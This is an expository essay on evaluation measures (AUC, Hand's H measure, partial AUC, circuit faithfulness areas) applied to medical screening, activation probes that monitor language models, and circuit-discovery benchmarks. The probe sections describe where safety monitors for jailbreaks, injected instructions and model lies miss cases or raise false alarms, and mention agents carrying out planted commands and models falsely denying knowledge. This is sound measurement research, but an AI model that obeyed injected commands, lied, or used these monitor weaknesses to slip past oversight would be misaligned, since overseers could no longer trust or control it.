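Hand's worked example uses data on 846 women aged 48 to 81, of whom 65 had osteoporosis. The aim was to develop a questionnaire for a first round of screening. Hand fitted a model to each of the 511 possible combinations of nine items, which included age, height, lost height and weekly beer consumption. He then ranked the models by AUC and by his own alternative, the H measure, which averages each model's lowest loss using the same cost weights for every model. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.58.

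The model with the highest AUC used eight items and the one with the highest H used five.

| | Best model by AUC | Best model by H |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.694 | 0.645 |
| H | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| Cost ratio at the most common score | about 55 | about 28 |

The last row comes from the values of c that Hand reports, 0.018 and 0.034. Comparing the two models by AUC gives most weight for one model to losses where a miss is about 55 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the other to losses where it is about 28 times as bad.

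The example supports Hand's claim about the weights better than it supports his alternative. The ROC curve of the eight-item model is higher almost everywhere, and the curves cross only near the bottom left corner, where a clinic would flag very few women. The H measure is higher for the five-item model because its standard weights peak where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they were equally bad, a clinic would follow up only women whose risk was above 50%, in a group where 8% have the disease, which would be a strange policy for a screening questionnaire. Hand objects to the AUC weighting misses and false alarms differently for the two models, but he says that weighting misses more heavily, as the AUC does here, is "not unreasonable".

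The figures may also overstate performance. Hand chose the best of 511 models using data that included only 65 women with the disease, and he warns that both measures tend to be too high when calculated on the data used to build a model.

### The H measure

To calculate H, a researcher chooses one set of weights over c, uses it for every test, and averages the lowest loss. H is then

1 − (average lowest loss of the test) ÷ (average lowest loss of a worthless test).

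Someone with a worthless test flags everyone or no one, whichever has the lower expected loss. An H of 0.062 therefore means the test reduces expected loss by 6.2% compared with having no information. Like net benefit, H depends on prevalence.

Hand would like researchers to choose weights to suit the problem, but he also proposed a default so that everyone would get the same result from the same data. He rejected the obvious choice, equal weights for all values of c, because it gives extreme cost ratios as much weight as moderate ones. His default, which he calls arbitrary, was the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6c(1 − c). It peaks at c = ½, where the two errors are equally bad, and falls to zero at both ends.

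With these weights, the CT reader who used five ratings has an H of 0.55 and the yes-or-no reader has 0.69. With Beta(2,10), which peaks where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the five-rating reader has 0.36 and the yes-or-no reader has 0.34. The comparison is fair in Hand's sense because the same weights apply to both readers, but the winner depends on which weights the researcher picks.

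### The reply from Flach and colleagues

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept Hand's algebra but reject the premise that users choose the threshold with the lowest loss. They argue that many users know nothing about ROC curves, and that the best threshold for one set of patients may not be the best for the next.

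They assume instead that c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and that the user picks a case at random, whatever c is, and uses its score as the threshold. The expected loss, scaled to equal the expected error rate, is then

2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) ÷ 2.

The second part is the same for every test on the same patients, so the test with the higher AUC has the lower expected loss. The cost weights are also the same for every test, so Hand's charge of incoherence no longer applies.

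Few people, if any, would choose a threshold this way. A hospital that did so with the first CT reader would get about 30% of scans wrong, compared with 18% at the best threshold. Even with a perfect test, it would get 25% wrong. With the yes-or-no reader, it would again get about 30% wrong, although that reader's own answers are wrong on only 10% of scans.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, call this interpretation correct but object to it on similar grounds. If the user chooses the threshold without regard to the cost, only the average cost matters, and the user would do better to pick the one threshold that suits that average. Setting the threshold at a random case's score also makes a clinic as likely to flag almost everyone as almost no one, yet nobody would plan to flag 90% of the population for a disease that affects one person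 in two million.

Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos had already shown in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…* (2013) that the argument doesn't need costs. If every score is an accurate probability of disease, the AUC increases linearly with the share of cases classified correctly, averaged over thresholds drawn from the test's own scores. Suppose one test gives many patients a probability near 0.9 and another gives hardly anyone such a probability. Comparing them by AUC means expecting to use a threshold near 0.9 often with the first test and rarely with the second.

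The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Flach and colleagues accept that two tests with the same AUC can have different expected losses if users choose their thresholds well and the cost weights are the same for both. For such users they recommend the area under a cost curve instead, which plots the lowest loss against a combination of cost and prevalence. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC is a coherent measure of how well a test separates two groups, and of its performance in screening when resources fix the share of people to follow up but that share is not yet known. In that case, the probability at which a clinic acts should vary from test to test, because whether it follows up one person depends on everyone else's scores.

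In that setting, if every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average true positive rate is π ÷ 2 + (1 − π) × AUC, a formula Hand gave in 2009. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the AUC for decisions such as allocating intensive care beds when the number of beds is still unknown. But a hospital that might have beds for 5% or 10% of patients is unlikely to have them for 90%, so equal weights rarely fit even here.

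Most of the remaining disagreement is about how people set thresholds, which algebra can't settle. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) suggest choosing a way of setting thresholds that fits what the user will know about costs and prevalence, then comparing the expected losses. Hand's premise roughly fits a clinic that works out its own threshold from local data, but not one that uses a manufacturer's setting without checking it, although that clinic isn't choosing at random either.

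### Choosing the weights

Flach and colleagues also point out that H is a rescaled version of the area under a cost curve, with Beta(2,2) in place of equal weights and with prevalence handled separately. They see Beta(2,2) as no less arbitrary than equal weights. Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain that when a user acts on a model's probabilities as they stand, the average loss with equal weights on c is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Forecasters have used this score for decades. Another common measure, log loss, gives extra weight to extreme cost ratios. Like H, the Brier score and log loss use the same cost weights for every model.

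Hand later changed his own default after hearing from researchers with very unbalanced data, one of whom had positives in only 0.032% of cases. With so few positives, treating the two errors as equally bad makes little sense, because calling every case negative would then lose almost nothing. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) therefore proposed Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π, the cost ratio implied by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. They say that the new default becomes Beta(2,2) when the classes are balanced, but their formula gives Beta(1.5,1.5), which is flatter.

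The peak is a poor guide to where most of the weight lies. When one case in 1,000 is positive, the new default peaks where a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but half of its weight falls on ratios below 2.4 and only about 0.2% on ratios of 999 or more.

This can change which test scores higher. At this prevalence, invented test B is better than invented test A at the ratio where the default weighting peaks. But H under the default is about 0.05 for A and 0.01 for B, because so much of the weight lies at low ratios. Hand and Anagnostopoulos include a parameter that narrows the spread without moving the peak, and a large enough value gives B the higher H.

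They also considered Beta(2, 1 ÷ π), which has the same peak but places half its weight on ratios above about 600. They rejected it because swapping the labels of the two classes would change the result. Requiring symmetry between the classes is mathematically reasonable, but it is unrelated to how bad a missed fraud or tumour is.

The H measure uses cost weights that don't depend on the test, but researchers still have to choose them. The weights appear in the formula, so readers can see and dispute them, which is an improvement. Much of that benefit is lost if researchers use the default weights without thinking about costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers set their own weights whenever they can.

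Few doctors could say how spread out a Beta distribution should be. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, prefer equal weights between a lower and an upper limit, which they find more intuitive. For the two CT readers, the one who used five ratings does better if both limits are between 3.4 and 11 false alarms per miss, and the yes-or-no reader does better if both are between 1 and 3.4. A hospital that knows which range applies to it can choose between the readers without an AUC or an H.

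## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. It might flag a lie, a request with dangerous consequences, or a refusal the model is about to give, sometimes before the model has written a word. A probe gives every case a score, so it has an ROC curve like a medical test, and papers on probes usually report the AUC.

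Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, use the simplest kind, a linear probe, to find faulty tool calls, the instructions that a model sends to other programs. If z is the list of activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the call, the score is

σ(w · z + b),

where training on labelled calls sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, the method behind many medical risk models. The language model itself doesn't change. Because every token has its own activations, a designer also has to decide how to combine them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare several ways, including averaging over the whole text and using only the last token.

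Probes take little extra compute to run because the model computes its activations anyway. Google has already added them to its production Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

### Four tests of an alarm

Someone who wants to use a probe as an alarm needs a false-alarm budget, the highest false positive rate they will accept. The aim is then to detect as many real cases as possible within it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tests whether probes with a high AUC can do this at budgets of 5% and 10%. The audit covers four tasks:

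- High-stakes requests: the monitor reads a request and predicts whether the stakes are high.
- Coming refusals: the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- Injected instructions: an agent (a model that acts through tools) receives a tool result in which an attacker has planted a command. Before the agent acts on that result, the monitor predicts whether it will carry out the command.
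- Failed browser tasks: the monitor reads an agent's activations before each action in a customer-management program and predicts whether the task will fail.

For each task, Gao compares a monitor that uses only visible information, mainly text, with one that uses activations and one that uses both. Gao uses separate cases for training the monitors, setting the thresholds and testing. Each threshold must keep the false positive rate on new cases of the same kind within the budget, with 95% confidence.

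### Why 59 negatives

The guarantee requires a minimum number of harmless cases. Suppose an operator scores m of them and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Now consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases scored below that mark. Each does so with probability 0.95, so if the cases are independent, the chance that they all do is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. That is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.9% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. In general,

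m ≥ log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(1 − budget).

A 10% budget needs 29 independent negatives, a 1% budget needs 299 and a 0.1% budget needs 2,995.

With more negatives, the operator can choose a lower threshold and detect more. With at least 93, for example, the threshold can be the second-highest score and still meet a 5% budget. Gao uses the lowest threshold that keeps the guarantee. At 5%, that is the highest of 69 scores for high-stakes requests, the second highest of 100 for injected instructions and the 12th highest of 372 for refusals.

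For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent negatives. The test set alone contained 2,237 browser actions, but actions within one task are not independent, so Gao counts task templates instead. Using the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold would leave a 31% chance that the false positive rate is above 5%, and a 9% chance that it is above 10%. Gao therefore sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm, and Gao does not report the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success. The activation monitor's AUC on the browser tasks was 0.874, which does not reflect the lack of enough independent negatives to set a threshold.

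### What the monitors detected

The table shows the share of positives detected and the false positive rate in the test at each budget.

| Task and monitor | AUC | Detected, 5% budget | False positives, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget | False positives, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Coming refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
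| Injected instructions, last-token activations | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Injected instructions, average activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Failed browser tasks, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. Gao set this threshold for the project, and it is not a general standard.

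For high-stakes requests, much of the shortfall comes from the cautious threshold. A new harmless request will exceed the highest of 69 scores only about once in 70 times, so a monitor with a 5% limit on false positives has a false positive rate near 1%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.957 would mean detecting 78% at a false positive rate of 5% but only 48% at 0.7%. By that standard, a detection rate of 64% is good, and more calibration data would probably raise it. More data would help less with refusals, where setting the activation monitor's threshold without the guarantee would have raised its detection rate at the 5% limit only from 72% to 75%.

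The AUC also understates how much the activations help. On high-stakes requests, adding them to the text monitor raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in detection is 15 to 43 percentage points.

Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 also appear in the benchmark's training data. The monitor still detected 71% of the other 762 at the 5% budget, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

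The task with injected instructions produced the widest gap. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case, since a real system might retry a task. In the completed test runs that reached the monitoring point, the agent carried out the planted command at least once in 38 cases and made at least one safe attempt in 75. Many cases had both and count in both groups. The monitor that averages activations had an AUC of 0.922, yet at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38.

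Part of that contrast arises because one figure is calculated over attempts and the other over cases. The 0.922 is the chance of ranking a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one, while the detection rate is the share of cases with at least one unsafe attempt flagged. Gao calculated the last-token monitor's AUC by case. It was only 0.803, and the monitor detected 2 of the 38 cases. The sample is also small. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the test as having insufficient support. A result of 0 out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

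At the 10% budget, the last-token monitor wrongly flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases evidently differed, so the guarantee, which covers only new cases of the same kind, did not apply to them.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the rate to 3% to 5%.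 An AUC can't reveal this error because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

### Ten chances to raise a false alarm

An agent may give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If the false positive rate at each chance is p, the probability of no alarm at that chance is 1 − p. Over n independent chances, the probability of no alarm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is

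1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a rate of 5% per chance, this gives 23% over five chances, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping the rate for a whole task at 5% over ten chances would require a rate of about 0.5% per chance.

Chances within one task are rarely independent. With ten chances per task and a 5% false-alarm rate per chance, the monitor interrupts 5% of harmless tasks if the same harmless feature triggers the alarm every time, and 50% if no task has more than one false alarm. As Gao points out, an operator therefore can't work out how many harmless tasks the monitor will interrupt from the rate per chance, however precisely it is measured. Gao avoids assuming independence within a task by setting the threshold on the highest score from each harmless case.

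A stricter threshold can greatly reduce detections. After the main test, Gao recalculated the results for injected instructions with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases when each case had one attempt and 2 of 38 when each had ten. At the 10% budget, the drop was much smaller, from 64% to 58%. These samples are small, but they suggest that a result for one number of attempts may not apply to a system that makes a different number.

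Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when a monitor runs continuously. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a monitor for a surgical robot that makes 15,850 decisions an hour. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. The paper uses the AUC to compare versions of the detector but warns that it "is not a deployment figure", because a few clean readings with very high scores can force the threshold up while barely changing the AUC.

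### One case in ten thousand

Most of what a monitor sees is harmless, and this affects how many of its alarms are real. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a monitor detects 64% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Among a million requests, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 64 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, known as the precision, is

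64 ÷ (64 + 49,995) = 0.13%,

or about one alarm in 782.

Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests had a false positive rate of 0.7% in the test, below the 5% allowed. At 0.7%, its precision would be about 1%. Raising precision to 50% at the same detection rate would require a false positive rate of 0.0064%, and certifying that rate would take nearly 47,000 independent negatives.

A test set with a high share of harmful cases can make a probe look much more precise than it would be where harm is rare. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe with an AUC of 0.853. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, it detects only 32% of harmful cases, yet its precision is 94%. Those figures imply that about 70% of the test cases were harmful. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.06%.

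A monitor with a precision of 0.13% can still be useful. Flagged requests are about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as requests in general, and only 5% of requests need a further check. If a check that uses more compute can examine 50,000 requests in a million, a probe that uses little compute is a reasonable way to choose them, and Gao suggests such a combination. Reading one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time. But if every alarm blocks a user or calls in a person, the monitor is worth using only if missing one dangerous request is at least as bad as raising about 780 false alarms.

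### When the higher AUC belongs to the worse alarm

A developer who picks the probe with the highest AUC may get fewer detections. Gao trained a second probe to predict refusals, this time to maximise the partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 10%. Its full AUC was lower than the first probe's (0.918 against 0.934), but at the 10% limit it had a higher detection rate (81.1% against 77.8%) and a lower false positive rate (6.7% against 8.7%).

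Gao presents this as an exploratory result because the test data had already been used. In a version trained for the 5% budget, detection fell from 72% to 57%. The example shows that the AUC and the quality of an alarm can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to train better probes.

Tyagi and Heimersheim report a small reversal of the same kind. They trained spam probes on emails, only one to ten of which were spam, then tested them on text messages. Training with many harmless emails instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. They call the results on text messages inconclusive.

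Tehabsim and colleagues provide a clearer case, in which two detectors for Llama-3 swap ranks. They tested both on twelve families of jailbreaks and set the thresholds using real users' prompts.

| Detector | Average AUC | Detected, 1% budget | Detected, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17% | 74% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 42% | 68% |

The two detectors had similar false positive rates at each budget. MTK, which also has the higher AUC, is the better choice if 5% false positives are tolerable. If the limit is 1%, the linear probe is better because it detects more than twice as many jailbreaks. Across all the models, no detector that reads activations or other internal signals detected more than 42% of jailbreaks on average at the 1% budget.

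An average over families can hide further gaps. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but detected only 0.2% of its prompts at the 5% budget. Nearly all of those prompts scored higher than most harmless ones but still fell below the threshold.

### What the AUC is good for

Researchers who report the AUC have reasons beyond habit. Yeats and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on how common the positives are. Among the language models in their main analysis, between about 9% and 16% of tool calls were faulty, so a comparison of precision would partly measure how often each model makes mistakes. The AUC lets them compare the probes themselves. It says less about the cost of using one. With a general-purpose version of Llama, their probes had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95, yet detecting 90% of the faulty calls meant flagging 15% to 35% of the correct ones. (Comparing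 probes this way is open to Hand's objection to fixed sensitivities.)

The AUC is also less noisy than detection at a very low false positive rate. It uses every pair of a positive and a negative, while a 1% threshold on 500 harmless prompts depends on the five or so with the highest scores. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, for one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, the share that MTK detected rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Mistral, they found that detection of the same family varied between 0% and 100% when MTK's reference prompts were redrawn, while the overall AUC stayed fairly stable across repeated runs of the detector. A researcher comparing two designs might well prefer the more stable AUC, but an operator needs to know about the instability because it affects what the alarm will detect.

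*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the area under a curve that plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the stretch from 10% to 100%. It also reports the ordinary AUC and detection at a 1% false positive rate. The logarithmic axis puts more weight on the rates that an operator might use. In the paper's tests, this measure closely tracked detection at the 1% rate, and it draws on more of the data than a single threshold does. The weighting still depends on where the axis starts, which someone has to choose because a logarithmic axis can't start at zero. A lower starting point gives more weight to the lowest rates, where the data are thinnest.

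A different defence of the AUC applies when nobody plans to use the probe as an alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) studies how far a model's activations separate lies from honest answers. It uses the AUC as its main measure because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it leaves strict limits on false positives to future work.

One of their probes detected 0% of lies on two data sets at the default threshold of 0.5, but the detection rate conceals that it failed differently on each. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing a user's gender, and the probe's AUC was 0.61, a weak signal in the right direction. In the second, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, and the AUC was 0.15, which means the probe usually scored lies below honest answers. The activations there did carry information about lying, but the relation the probe had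 learned from its training lies was reversed.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar problem with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a test for flattery, one oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, no better than guessing. It tended to answer "No" whatever the question. Using the difference between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" instead gave an AUC of 0.83, so a better threshold could have made its answers more accurate.

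Even for questions about what activations encode, the AUC depends on which negatives the researchers choose, though not on how many. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to recognise web pages on which an attacker had placed a banner with malicious instructions. Against clean pages, its AUC was 0.998. The researchers then put gibberish banners of the same size, position and font on the same pages. Against those, the AUC was 0.489, about what guessing would give. The probe may have learned mainly to notice a banner with text on it. With only 20 pages of each kind, the second figure is imprecise, and Li and colleagues do not conclude that the probe ignores what the banner says.

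The AUC can also fall when part of an evaluation becomes more thorough. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studies an audit in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation for safety. The audit does not use activations. Its AUC is the chance that a normal model gets a better safety grade than a version of itself with its refusals removed. When Gautam and colleagues replaced the questioner with a stronger model and kept the same grader, the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest model tested, from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle one and from 1.000 to 0.995 for the largest.

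They explain that the stronger questioner drew more failures out of the normal models, so their grades fell towards those of the altered versions, which were already near the bottom of the scale. They conclude that the AUC is a good check on whether an audit can separate safe models from unsafe ones, but a poor way to choose a questioner, because it doesn't measure how hard the questioner pushes. The loss of separation is still a disadvantage for a buyer who only wants to tell the two kinds of model apart. The size of the effect is uncertain, since each group had only ten runs. With a larger model as the grader, the stronger questioner raised the AUC for the smallest model from 0.955 to 1.000.

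## Faithfulness curves for circuits inside language models

A probe can show that a model's activations carry some piece of information, but not which parts of the model use it. To find those parts, researchers look for circuits. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are its components, mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process it at each token. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular task.

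Researchers hope to find circuits small enough for a person to understand. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines published circuits, three of which have 24, 235 and 963 edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in the whole of GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, and 1.59 million in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A larger circuit usually reproduces more of the model's behaviour but is harder to understand, so researchers plot how much a circuit reproduces against its size.

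### Scoring one circuit

A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Ann and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to", a model should predict "Ann". Replacing the second "Ben" with "Carl" gives a corrupted prompt that no longer shows whether Ann or Ben gets the bill.

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but ablate every edge outside the circuit, meaning they replace the signal it carries. The replacement can be the signal from another prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero, and this choice can decide the result. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part of the model that outputs the same nonzero value on every prompt. If a circuit omits that part, setting the part's value to zero is likely to make the circuit look very bad, while resampling makes it look very good because the replacement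 value is identical.

Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the right answer, such as the gap between the raw scores, or logits, that it gives "Ann" and "Ben". The circuit's faithfulness is then

(m for the circuit − m with every edge replaced) ÷ (m for the full model − m with every edge replaced).

As an invented example, suppose m is 3 for the full model and −1 with every edge replaced. A circuit with an m of 2 recovers 3 of the 4 points between them, so its faithfulness is 0.75. If its m were 5, its faithfulness would be 1.5. Values above 1 are possible because some components push against the right answer, and a circuit without them can prefer that answer more strongly than the full model does. (Researchers also use "faithfulness" for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is a separate question.)

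### One curve, two areas

In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC test.

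Many discovery methods score each edge by importance, so keeping the top 10% of edges gives a larger circuit than keeping the top 1%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest based on the benchmark. For each model and task, entrants supplied either nine circuits, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, or scores from which the organisers could build them. The full model is a tenth point, where faithfulness is always 1.

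The benchmark summarises results across sizes because it is meant to grade discovery methods, not individual circuits. A ranking of edges doesn't determine how many edges belong in the circuit, and the curves of two methods can cross, so a comparison at one size may not hold at another. *MIB*, a web page that introduces the benchmark, explains that there are two summaries because people use "circuit" in two ways. Some mean the part of a model responsible for doing a task well, while others mean the smallest part that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures.

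The first summary, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), suits the first meaning. It is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges,

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

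If faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two areas, CPR and CMD, always add up to the same total, so they rank methods identically. The rankings can differ when faithfulness exceeds 1. Over a stretch where faithfulness is 1.5, a method gets 1.5 times the CPR of a perfect copy of the model, but its CMD worsens as much as it would if faithfulness were 0.5.

The benchmark also ranks edges differently when building circuits for the two measures, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. An edge has a negative score if it works against the right answer. For CPR, the benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores, so strongly negative edges come last. For CMD, it ignores the sign, so those edges come near the top. A method's CPR and CMD may therefore be measured on two different sets of circuits.

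CPR has no natural maximum. For IOI on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.6 for the standard method, which means that the method's circuits recovered 5.6 times the full model's effect, averaged over the size axis. These circuits may be useful for improving the model's performance on the task, but they are a poor description of what the model does.

### No method wins on both

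Many of the contest's methods build on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the signal on each edge were replaced. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and original prompts, interpolating either the inputs or the activations.

On IOI, both versions of EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on all four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. EAP-IG did worse on the science questions. On the harder set, which the contest ran only with Llama-3.1, it scored 0.22 with inputs and 0.37 with activations, while plain EAP scored 0.18.

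Three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods and got the highest CPR for IOI on GPT-2 Small, 2.43, but a simpler combination from the same team had a slightly better CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins because the best one depends on the measure. The two measures differ widely on the colour questions with Llama-3.1.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
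|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.45 | 1.22 |

The method with the best CPR of the four has by far the worst CMD. This test set has only 50 questions, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.14 is large.

A CPR close to 1 doesn't prove a good match either, because circuits that overshoot at some sizes can offset circuits that fall short at others. CMD counts both overshoot and shortfall as errors.

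The benchmark includes a fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, because it isn't clear what the highest or lowest possible faithfulness is. Scores for recovering that circuit rank the methods differently than CMD does. EAP-IG with activations did best (0.81), and a version of EAP that replaces signals with their averages came second (0.78). On GPT-2 Small, that version's CMD for IOI was 0.29, about ten times as bad as plain EAP's. One small artificial model isn't enough to establish which ranking is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the mechanism.

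### Half the area is above 50%

The ten sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the benchmark calculates the areas on a linear one. The range from 50% to 100% of the edges therefore makes up half of the axis, and the range below 1% makes up 0.9%. For Llama-3.1, a circuit with half the edges has about 800,000 of them. The smallest circuit tested has 0.1% of the edges, or about 1,600, which is still more than any of the three published circuits mentioned above.

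The table shows the weight each size gets if straight lines join the points. The weights follow from the ten sizes by simple arithmetic and do not come from the benchmark's documents. The last two columns give the faithfulness of two hypothetical discovery methods, A and B.

| Share of edges | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
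| 0.2% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 12% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 10% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2% | 2% | 12% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5% | 4% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100% | 25% | 5% | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each method's distance from 1 by the linear weights gives a CMD of 0.080 for A and 0.069 for B, so B scores better. Since neither method exceeds 1, B also has the higher CPR, 0.930 against 0.919. Yet with 1% of the edges, A recovers 80% of the model's performance and B recovers none. B is better only for circuits with more than about 15% of the edges. On a logarithmic axis, the average distance from 1 is 0.24 for A and 0.58 for B, so A scores much better.

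If a method's nine circuits all recovered nothing, its CMD would be only 0.75 with linear weights, because the full model is always perfectly faithful and carries a quarter of the weight. On a logarithmic axis, the same method would score 0.95. The published results fit the linear weights, since edges chosen at random scored 0.75 for IOI on GPT-2 Small and for arithmetic on Llama-3.1.

No method can change the last point. The circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together carry 80% of the remaining weight. Suppose two methods perform equally except at the four smallest sizes, where one recovers everything and the other nothing. Their CMDs would differ by 0.014. An extra error of 0.035 at the 50% size alone would raise a method's CMD by the same amount.

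That is large compared with some of the improvements researchers report. For IOI on GPT-2 Small, Nikankin and colleagues lowered the CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 by choosing edges more carefully. They note that their approach helps particularly with smaller circuits, where even a large improvement would barely show up in the CMD.

Smaller circuits do score better on the linear axis, but the same proportional reduction in size improves the score less as circuits shrink. If a method's circuits recover nothing below some size and everything from that size up, lowering that size from 50% of the edges to 5% improves its CMD by 0.315. Lowering it from 5% to 0.5%, another tenfold reduction, improves CMD by only 0.0315. The second reduction may well matter more to someone who hopes to read the circuit.

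A linear axis counts every edge equally, which suits someone who wants to remove as much of the model as possible without changing its behaviour. A logarithmic axis needs a starting point, as it did for the false positive rates of probes, and a lower starting point gives more weight to tiny circuits. The starting point matters little in this example, because A scores better on any logarithmic axis that starts at 5% or below.

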